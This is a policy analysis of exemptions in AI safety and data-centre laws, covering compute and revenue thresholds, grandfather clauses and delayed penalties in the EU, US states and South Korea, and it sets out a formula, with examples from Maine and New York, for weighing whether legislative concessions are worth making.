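| Grandfather clause for designs (EU high-risk systems) | Providers that made one sale before the cut-off | Until a significant change; 2030 for public authorities | Shrinks only as providers redesign or withdraw products | Easily, by selling early | A late first sale or a significant change |
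| Grandfather clause for construction (New York's data center bill) | Developers that broke ground in time | The one-year pause | Exempt buildings remain, as a falling share of the total | Easily, if a little site work counts | When construction began |
| Carve-out for one project (proposed in Maine) | One developer | The whole pause | Stays the same size unless the project expands | With difficulty | Which project it is |
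| Carve-out for a category (EU national security) | Agencies and their suppliers | No end date | Grows with the activity | Easily, by relabeling the purpose | That the system also has another use |
| Compute threshold (California, New York) | Developers of smaller models | Until legislators change it | Fewer large models escape, but those that do become more capable | Fairly easily, by distilling larger models | How many operations the training took |
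| Revenue threshold (California, New York) | Startups and some foreign developers, from most duties | Until revenue passes $500 million | Shrinks as companies grow | With difficulty | The revenue of the developer and its affiliates |
| Delay in fines (EU, South Korea) | Everyone, from penalties | A year or more | Ends on one day, unless officials extend it | By lobbying for an extension | Nothing until the delay ends |
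| Weaker duties or fines (California, New York) | Nobody entirely | No end date | Stays the same | Easily, where developers set their own standards | A breach of the weaker duty |

### Hosted models disappear, but released weights remain

Most leading developers sell access to models that run on their own servers, and they replace these models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its service for software developers in July. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and retired it a year later. GPT-4o lasted longer, partly because users protested when OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025. OpenAI removed it again in February 2026, 21 months after its release.

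Anthropic kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet available for a year. If a developer did the same with a model released in July 2025, it would withdraw the model a year before the EU's duties for older models begin. The extra time would in effect exempt that model permanently, but few people would still be using it toward the end. The three highest-scoring models in a September 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol) were all released in 2026.

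People can keep using published weights whatever duties the developer later takes on. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model was about six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. An open model released just before a cut-off date could therefore be roughly as good at hacking as the best closed models were half a year earlier. It would keep that ability indefinitely and become less dangerous only if defenders improved.

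Grandfathered data centers last for decades, but their number is fixed once the cut-off date has passed. A category carve-out also covers products not yet invented. Suppose each exempts 100 systems today. If owners retire half of the remaining grandfathered systems every two years, about 12 are left after six years. If the exempt category grows by 20 percent a year, it contains about 300 systems by then.

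### How many models exceed the compute thresholds

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had 33 models above 10^25 operations. No count as complete has followed, so the best estimate of the current number is a forecast. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, gives these totals, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
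| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning assumed that the total computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would spend 30 to 40 percent of it on training models they release. They then divided that share among larger and smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. Their method reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its ranges, but this is a weak test because they built the method using data from those years.

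The totals include retired models, but a regulator's workload depends more on new releases. The middle forecasts imply 34 new models above 10^26 in 2028. The totals also differ from the number of models a law covers. For example, some Chinese models may never reach the EU market.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result, with about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 (61 in its low scenario and 528 in its high one). Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their data were independent.

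Since then, the largest known training run has not grown as expected. At the earlier fivefold annual rate, the largest run would have reached about 2.5 × 10^27 operations by July 2026, a year after Grok 4's release. But Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest in September 2026. Developers may have trained larger models without publishing the figures, or used their computing power elsewhere. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that they spent heavily on experiments to make training more efficient. It adds that reviewers did not judge Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, despite its larger training run.

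Legislators could keep the number of covered models steady by tying the threshold to the largest training run so far. If a law covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, Kumar and Manning estimate that it would cover about 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. But a dangerous model could lose coverage just because a competitor had trained a bigger one. Officials would also need to know how much compute the largest run used, which is often secret.

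### How capable models stay below a threshold

A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training runs grow, but the models below it also become more capable, because developers are learning to get the same ability from less training compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by two thirds each year. If the threshold is 10^26 operations, a developer in 2027 could match a 2025 model trained with 9 × 10^26 operations without exceeding it.

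Distillation has the same effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation and the reuse of existing models as ways to reach comparable abilities with much less compute. Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that more efficient model designs may make legal definitions based on the number of operations unsustainable.

Developers can also use more computation when a model runs, and none of it counts toward a training threshold. They can let the model reason for longer, or have it attempt a task many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem in 10 percent of independent attempts, it will solve it at least once in 20 attempts about 88 percent of the time. Repeated attempts help most when a program can check the answers, as it often can in coding or hacking.

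*Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold laws and found none that imposes a duty based on run-time computation. It suggests that an ability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons extensively. This hundredfold reduction is illustrative, and the real figure would vary by task. But developers can use more run-time computation every year. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

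The California and New York laws mainly require documents and incident reports, which cost little next to a large training run, so few developers are likely to stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations just to avoid them. Capable models fall below the thresholds mostly because developers make training cheaper for ordinary commercial reasons. A strict ban above a threshold would give developers a stronger reason to stay below it. Nvidia had such a reason when it redesigned its chips, because it would otherwise have lost most of its sales of them in China.

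### Which developers the revenue test includes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon easily pass the $500 million revenue test in the California and New York laws. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, passes when the revenue of the rest of SpaceX is counted. Alibaba and ByteDance would pass too, if the laws covered their models. The full duties also require that a company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and not all of these companies have disclosed whether they have.

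The revenue test leaves out well-funded startups like Safe Superintelligence, which was founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The company had raised about $3 billion by mid-2025 without releasing a product. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the startup.

Some successful open-weight developers may also escape coverage. Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 led Epoch AI's ranking of open models for cyber capabilities in October 2026, had annual revenue far below $500 million before it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. DeepSeek is harder to classify because its founder also controls the hedge fund High-Flyer, and officials might have to add the fund's revenue to DeepSeek's. Revenue doesn't matter for DeepSeek's V3 model, because its training took only a few times 10^24 operations, which is below the compute threshold.

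Because the test is based on the previous year, fast-growing companies get extra time. A developer that earns $200 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 has only the basic duties throughout 2027. Its full duties begin in January 2028, perhaps after it has released several frontier models.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned, describes useful thresholds as "pragmatic compromises" between what matters and what officials can measure. Revenue is easy to measure, since companies already keep accounts, and a revenue threshold identifies those that can afford compliance staff. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a model is no safer when its developer has few customers, and a startup may have fewer people working on safety than Google.

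### What a regulator has to prove

How well a cut-off date works depends on the evidence of when a product was first released or sold. Open-weight models are fairly easy to date because thousands of people may hold dated copies, and a digital fingerprint shows whether two files are identical. For a hosted model, the launch announcement helps, but outsiders cannot see whether the developer has since replaced the model under the same name. A product sold privately to one customer just before the cut-off is the hardest to date, because officials would probably have to rely on the seller's contracts and server records.

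Laws differ on whether an update counts as a new model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, releases it in July 2025 and adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning in 2026. California adds the two figures, and the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above its 10^26 threshold, so the model becomes a frontier model. Under the European Commission's guidelines it is still the July 2025 model, so the developer keeps its extra time to comply. California officials would need a record of all the training, while European officials would need to know which training run the model came from.

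Developers hold both kinds of record, and the EU relies on developers to report that a model has crossed 10^25 operations. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk (European Commission's *Article 52*). Competitors and researchers could point out a model missing from the list, but they could seldom prove that it belonged there.

Outside estimates of training compute are too rough to settle most disputes over whether a model exceeded a threshold. Epoch AI's *AI Models* treats its "Confident" estimates as accurate within a factor of 3, "Likely" ones within 10 and "Speculative" ones within 30. A "Confident" estimate would therefore have to be at least 3 × 10^26 FLOP to show that a model exceeded 10^26. The estimate for Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26, is high enough if it is accurate within a factor of 3. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which includes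 values on both sides of the threshold.

SB 53 does not require cloud companies to check a developer's compute figure, and the largest developers increasingly use their own data centers. Officials could check the figure against training logs and electricity records if the law let them demand these. Without that power, they depend on developers to report honestly or on whistleblowers to come forward.

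Some duties are hard to enforce even against a company that is clearly covered. The California and New York laws both refer to "extensive" use of a model inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that neither defines the term by hours, number of users or anything else. A developer that lets 200 engineers use an unreleased model every day could argue that it is still testing. The paper adds that developers set some of the risk thresholds themselves, which leaves officials little to enforce beyond a company's own promises.

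### South Korea: a high threshold and a year without fines

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, combines a high compute threshold with a delay in penalties. Its safety rules apply to "high-performance AI", which starts at 10^26 operations of training compute, according to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. Separate rules cover generative AI and "high-impact AI" in sensitive fields, regardless of training compute.

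The Ministry of Science and ICT said in September 2025 that no Korean or foreign model met the threshold for the safety rules, though it expected some to do so soon. Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI* reports that when the law took effect, the ministry still believed the rules covered no existing model.

That view is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates for Grok-3 and Grok 4, both released in 2025. Even if the Grok-3 figure were three times too high, the model would still exceed 10^26. According to ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the law has a second condition, that a system operate in a way that may pose systemic risk. The ministry may have decided that the Grok models did not meet it, or it may have counted only figures that developers had confirmed. The forecasts put roughly 24 to 30 models above 10^26 by the end of 2026, so the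 ministry's January statement may already be out of date.

A developer of a covered model would have little to fear at first. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists the only three grounds for a fine:

- failing to give users the required notice about AI
- failing to appoint a local representative, for larger foreign companies
- ignoring an order to correct a violation

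Breaking a safety rule is not on the list of finable violations, so the ministry must first order the developer to comply and can fine it only if it ignores the order. But Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, says the grace period of at least one year also covers investigations and corrective orders. If so, investigations, orders and fines for safety violations are all suspended until at least January 2027. The ministry has said it may extend the period.

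The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,300. Training the smallest covered model takes 10^26 operations, which cost roughly $70 million at 2024 prices, so the fine is 0.03 percent of the training cost. A large developer would probably care more about its reputation and its relations with the Korean government than about the fine.

The ministry added the grace period through its implementing decree, months after the legislature had passed the act, so it did not need the delay to win votes. According to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025), the ministry wanted to reduce confusion and costs for companies but refused requests to suspend the duties themselves. In practice, the grace period may differ little from a suspension. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents in which the stated aim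 is an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) makes a different criticism of the law, arguing that oversight should depend on how systems perform and not on "arbitrary training inputs". The think tank wants the country's AI Safety Research Institute to test systems already in use. Such tests could catch a distilled model trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. But they would come too late for risks that arise before release, such as the theft of a model's weights, and the institute would have to choose which of many systems to test.

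The high threshold and the delay will probably matter less over time, as developers train larger models and the grace period runs out. The low maximum fine will not change unless the National Assembly amends the act.

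## How to judge whether a concession is worth its cost

A sponsor under pressure to weaken a bill can refuse, which keeps the full law possible but risks getting no law, or concede, which makes passage more likely but the law less valuable. The rule below for comparing these options is original to this reference. It requires four numbers, most of which a sponsor can only guess.

### The rule and two examples

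- p0 is the chance that the bill becomes law without the concession.
- p1 is the chance that it becomes law with the concession.
- c is the share of the law's value that the concession gives up.
- w is the value of what follows if the bill fails, as a share of the full law's value.

The full law's value is set at 1 and includes only what the law would add to existing law. The last number, w, is rarely zero, because a governor may act by executive order, towns may pass their own rules, or the sponsor may get a better bill passed the next year.

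A sponsor who refuses can expect p0 + (1 − p0)w on average. A sponsor who concedes can expect p1(1 − c) + (1 − p1)w. Subtracting w from both leaves p0(1 − w) for refusing and p1(1 − c − w) for conceding, so conceding is better when:

c < (p1 − p0)(1 − w) / p1

In the first example, a bill has a 30 percent chance of passing as it stands and an 80 percent chance with an exemption. If the bill fails, 20 percent of the law's value remains. The most the sponsor should give up is 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.8, or 50 percent of the law's value. The sponsor should therefore accept an exemption that gives up a third of that value and refuse one that gives up two thirds.

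In the second example, the bill has a 70 percent chance of passing without the exemption and an 80 percent chance with it. Failure would leave 40 percent of the value, so the limit is 0.1 × 0.6 / 0.8, or 7.5 percent. The second sponsor should therefore give up very little, even though the chance of passage with the exemption is the same in both examples.

If the bill has no chance without the concession, the limit is 1 − w, however likely the weakened bill is to pass. The sponsor then only has to decide whether the weakened law would be better than what would happen if the bill failed. If the concession loses as many votes as it gains, the limit is zero.

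### Maine, where the governor had stated her terms

Governor Mills had said publicly that she wanted an exemption for the Jay data center, and the bill's supporters could not override a veto. If they believed her, p0 was close to zero. A reasonable guess for w might be 0.3, since towns could adopt their own pauses and the legislature could try again in 2027 under a new governor. The table shows how the limit changes with these guesses.

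| What the sponsors believe | p0 | p1 | w | Most they should give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The governor means it | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 70% |
| She may back down | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 44% |
| She means it, but a good law is likely in 2027 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 40% |

Estimating c is harder because Jay may have accounted for most of what the pause would have stopped. According to IT Brew's *Maine's data center moratorium suspends large projects* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Representative Sachs, said in April that the only project in development was at the former Loring Air Force Base, which was below the 20-megawatt threshold. That left the Jay and Sanford proposals, which emerged while legislators were considering the bill. If Sanford was unlikely to go ahead, exempting Jay would have given up most of the pause's immediate effect.

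But the pause would also have stopped developers who had not yet come forward, and the exemption would have left the bill's study council intact. Sachs evidently expected the pause to do more than stop one project. After the veto, she warned of consequences "for all ratepayers, our electric grid, our environment", according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*.

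If Jay made up 25 percent of the law's value, the sponsors should have conceded under all three sets of guesses. If it made up 60 percent, they should have conceded only if they believed the governor and expected little from 2027. Their refusal is therefore defensible only if they thought Jay was a large part of the problem.

NHPR's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026) reported that by June 12, seven weeks after the veto, Sentinel had pulled out and the project was on hold. In November, the mill's owner, JGT2, filed preliminary paperwork to revive the project and said it intended to reach an agreement with Sentinel (WSHU's *Former Jay paper mill again eyed for data center* (2026)). An exemption would probably have set the sponsors back less than they feared, at least in 2026. The veto also set them back less than they feared, because the project they most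 wanted to stop did not go ahead that summer.

### SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

In August 2024, Senator Wiener did not know what Governor Newsom would sign. He might have guessed that the amendments to SB 1047 raised the chance of a signature from 20 to 30 percent. With w at 0.3, the limit would then be 23 percent. It would be 42 percent if the amendments raised the chance from 20 to 50 percent, and zero if they had no effect on Newsom.

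Those amendments removed most penalties that applied before harm occurred, but they also added public safety plans and earlier audits, so c might have been about 20 percent. On the first guess, Wiener was barely right to concede. The veto does not prove him wrong, because a bill with a 30 percent chance of being signed fails seven times in ten. Anthropic's cautious support was worth a concession only if it made Newsom more likely to sign.

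For the RAISE Act, Governor Hochul's reported veto threat suggests that the chance of enactment without a concession (p0) was about 0.1, and her promise to sign an agreed text suggests that the chance with one (p1) was about 0.95. If failure would still have left the sponsors with 30 percent of the full bill's value (w = 0.3), they could have conceded up to 63 percent of that value. Hochul's first offer, a near copy of California's law, would have added little. If it gave up 90 percent of the bill's value, the sponsors were right to refuse it.

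The final deal restored the 72-hour reports and created a new office, but omitted the ban on unsafe deployment. If it gave up 60 percent, it was barely worth accepting. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.5 lowers the limit to 45 percent, and raising p0 from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers it to 41 percent, so with either change the deal would not be worth accepting. Someone who considered the ban the whole point of the bill would set c much higher and also reject the deal.

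### Calling a bluff

A governor who threatens a veto may be bluffing. Hochul went beyond her supposed best offer, while Mills carried out her threat.

A sponsor can also use the rule to work out how likely a threat must be to be a bluff before calling it. With p1 at 0.8 and w at 0.3, Maine's sponsors should have refused to exempt a project worth 25 percent of the law only if they saw at least a 51 percent chance of getting the full bill. For a project worth 60 percent, an 11 percent chance would have been enough. When the demand is large, refusing can therefore be sensible even if the threat is probably real.

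The political damage a veto would do is some evidence of whether the threat to veto is real. *Jay data center developer sought to give Janet Mills 'cover'* (O'Connor, 2026) describes emails showing that the developer solicited local letters to give the governor "cover" for the veto, which the developer apparently thought she needed. But the letters also made the threat easier to carry out, and the Office of the Governor of Maine cited support from the town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce in her veto message.

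Whether a concession is worth making also depends on whether the two sides can keep talking after a refusal. New York's sponsors could reject Hochul's first offer in the autumn because she did not have to decide until December. Maine's legislators sent Mills a finished bill near the end of their session, which left little time for another round of negotiation.

### One exemption invites more

Exempting one project gives every other developer a reason to ask for the same treatment. In Maine, the proposed exemption process was already aimed at two projects, in Jay and Sanford, according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). Representative Boyer said in the House debate that the measure should be "all or nothing", according to Citizen Portal's AI-generated summary, *House narrows data-center moratorium, rejects narrow carve-out for Jay project* (2026).

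A sponsor can include this risk in c. If exempting Jay gives up 25 percent of the law's value and creates a 50 percent chance of a second exemption that gives up another 15 percent, the expected loss is 32.5 percent, still below every limit in the Maine table. The risk is smaller for a 15-month pause than for a permanent law because later applicants have less time to organize.

Sachs told the Sun Journal that she had written the pause in Maine's bill so that the Loring project could continue. A threshold is easier to defend than a named exemption, since any developer can qualify by building a smaller data center. Still, the sponsors had already accepted that the pause could leave room for a project with local support.

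### Whether a weak law blocks a stronger one

Legislators who have passed a weak law may feel they have dealt with the problem, and companies can cite it as a reason to do no more. A weak law can also create an office, records and a group of supporters that make the next law easier to pass. To allow for both effects, a sponsor has to estimate how the law will change after it passes.

Suppose a concession gives up half of a law's value. If there is a 40 percent chance that legislators later restore half of what they gave up, the expected loss falls from 50 to 40 percent of the law's value. If there is instead a 40 percent chance that opponents later remove half of what remains, the expected loss rises to 60 percent. A law passed without the concession may also be weakened later, as Colorado's original AI act was when the state replaced it in May 2026.

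Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the best-known study of this problem, follows major US reforms after Congress passed them. It concludes that lasting reforms change the politics around them by breaking up the arrangements that sustained the old policy. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, for instance, it also abolished the board that had protected them from competition. The market for acid-rain permits lasted because the bargain behind it outlasted the politicians who made it.

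The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many special tax breaks in exchange for lower rates, but left in place the incentives that had led members of Congress to create those breaks. By 2005, Congress had made more than 15,000 changes to the tax code, many of which hindered or reversed the reform, according to a review of Patashnik's book in Democracy Journal.

Concessions can help or hurt a law's survival. Patashnik writes that "side payments are often needed" to pass laws that serve the general public, and the review adds that they can make a law easier to accept once in force. A law that passes with broad support also tends to change less. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, cite research showing that a later Congress is more likely to amend a law if more legislators voted against it, although some of those amendments strengthen the law.

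But a concession can leave a law with no one who wants to defend it. The Model Cities program of the 1960s was meant to concentrate help on about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its sponsors spread the same amount of money so widely that 227 congressional districts were eligible. Each place got too little money to care about the program, and the government folded it into another one a few years later.

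Social Security developed in the opposite direction. Under the 1935 law, the government would collect taxes from 1937 but not start paying retirement benefits until 1942. In 1939, Congress moved the start of benefits to 1940 and extended them to surviving family members, and in 1950 it made them more generous. Patashnik and Zelizer say these changes helped secure the program's future.

AI safety laws are unlikely to follow the same path on their own because, unlike Social Security, they don't send people money. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Patashnik said that laws with scattered beneficiaries and concentrated losers are likely to run into trouble, and that activists have to feel good enough about a law to defend it after it passes. If a sponsor concedes so much that the bill's strongest supporters lose interest, the concessions may therefore weaken the law more than the changes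 to its text suggest.

The audits that Illinois added to the California and New York model support the hopeful view, but these laws are young. Patashnik cites research which found that government programs had about a 1 percent chance of being terminated in each year of their first decade, or roughly 10 percent in total, and a considerably higher chance of major change. The research covered programs rather than safety rules, so the figures are only a rough guide.

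### The case for holding out

Waiting is most attractive when public opinion is moving toward the sponsor. In July 2026, four New Mexico legislators proposed a pause on large data centers, and colleagues told them it was "dead on arrival". KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026) reports that by December, the governor-elect, Deb Haaland, had promised to order a pause on her first day in office, and more Democratic legislators supported one. If the sponsors had given up half of their proposal in July to win a few votes, they might have conceded more than necessary.

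Maine has moved in the same direction since the veto. At least eight communities voted in November to slow data center development, and two legislators who had supported the vetoed bill announced a new plan to regulate data centers (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). Governor-elect Hannah Pingree said that Jay should not be a data center "testing ground" (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*). These developments make a high w for Maine look more reasonable than it did in April.

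Refusing to concede can also preserve a clear proposal for voters and later candidates to support. But supporters who join late can bring new concessions. Representative Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the New Mexico sponsors, said that some of the pause's new supporters had helped bring Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre AI data center campus, to the state. She accused them of "co-opting those efforts to dilute them". Representative Nathan Small, one of the new supporters, replied that he was responding to his constituents' concerns about electricity and water. Neither state has passed a stronger law yet, so it is too early to say that waiting worked.

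Delay also does more harm when its effects are hard to reverse. A legislature that misses a year of safety reports can require them the next year, but it can't easily remove a data center built in the meantime. Holding out against a concession therefore makes more sense for a reporting duty than for a pause on construction, unless few developers are ready to build.

### Limiting the cost through drafting

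A sponsor who concedes can often lower c by writing the exemption more carefully. The cut-off date should normally be the day the sponsor announces the bill. Arizona's experience shows the danger of a later date. The state approved 107 applications for data center tax exemptions before a three-year pause in the exemptions took effect, according to Attorney General Kris Mayes (Boan, in *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*).

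A cap on size protects legislators when they don't know how large a project will become. Sachs said that Tony McDonald, the Jay developer, told her in February that the data center would use 150 to 225 megawatts. McDonald said it was limited to 82, and that the larger numbers were what the utility could supply without grid upgrades (IT Brew's *After Maine data center moratorium veto, one project expected to move forward* (2026)). An exemption capped at 82 megawatts would have made the dispute much less important. If exempting the project at 225 megawatts would have lost 60 percent of the law's value, and the loss was proportional to the project's size, the cap would have cut c to about 22 percent.

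Legislators should put an end date on the exemption, so that the beneficiary has to ask for an extension, but not on the safety duty. Patashnik advises that laws with scattered beneficiaries last at least a decade, because no well-organized group will press to renew them. A company that benefits from an exemption will press for renewal, so the clause should let only the legislature extend it, not an agency.

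The exemption should also end if the beneficiary makes a major change, preferably defined by metered electricity or water use. Exempt parties should report what they are doing, because legislators have to guess c when they vote, and reports let them check the guess before the exemption expires.

### A loose exemption rewritten

An imaginary bill announced on March 2, 2026, would pause large data centers until November 1, 2027. Its sponsor agrees to this exemption:

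> This Act does not apply to data centers under development in this state when it takes effect.

A developer could meet that condition by taking an option on a field the day before. The exemption has no limit on size and no end date, and it covers any permanent rules in the act as well as the pause. A tighter version would be:

> The pause does not apply to a data center if, on March 2, 2026, its developer owned or leased the site and had a signed agreement with a utility for its electricity. The exemption covers the electricity demand in that agreement, up to 82 megawatts, and water use of up to 300,000 gallons a day. These limits remain in force until the state adopts permanent rules for data centers. The exemption ends on October 1, 2026, unless the developer has begun installing permanent electrical or cooling equipment. Only the legislature may extend this date. The exemption also ends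 if the developer applies to exceed either limit, or if metered use exceeds either for a full month. Every three months, the developer must report its construction progress, electricity use and water use to the utility regulator, which must publish the report. Agencies may not issue further permits while a report is overdue. The developer must follow every other part of this Act.

The limits on electricity and water come from McDonald's own description of the Jay project in Sun Journal's *Developer of data center for Jay mill seeks exemption to proposed legislation* (2026). He also said site work would begin in July and finish by mid-December, so the October deadline allows for some delay. It is hard for a developer to object to conditions based on his own promises. Mills had asked for an exemption "with appropriate guardrails", so she might still have signed a bill with conditions like these.

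JGT2 bought the mill in 2023, so it would have met the ownership condition, but it would also have needed a signed electricity agreement by March 2. The threat to withhold later permits would have mattered too. McDonald told the Sun Journal that he had the permits to start construction but not all those he would need at the end.

Sentinel's withdrawal in June would have tested the third clause. JGT2 was still filing preliminary paperwork in November. On that timetable, the tight exemption would have expired in October and the pause would have covered the project for another 13 months. The loose exemption would have continued while the project's owner looked for another operator. Sentinel might also have stayed if the project had been exempt, in which case the cap would have limited the project to what McDonald had described.

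Legislators could apply the same devices to AI models. They could exempt only models released before the bill was announced, and end the exemption after a year or once the developer had added more than 10 percent to the original training compute. They could still require the developer to report serious incidents from the first day.
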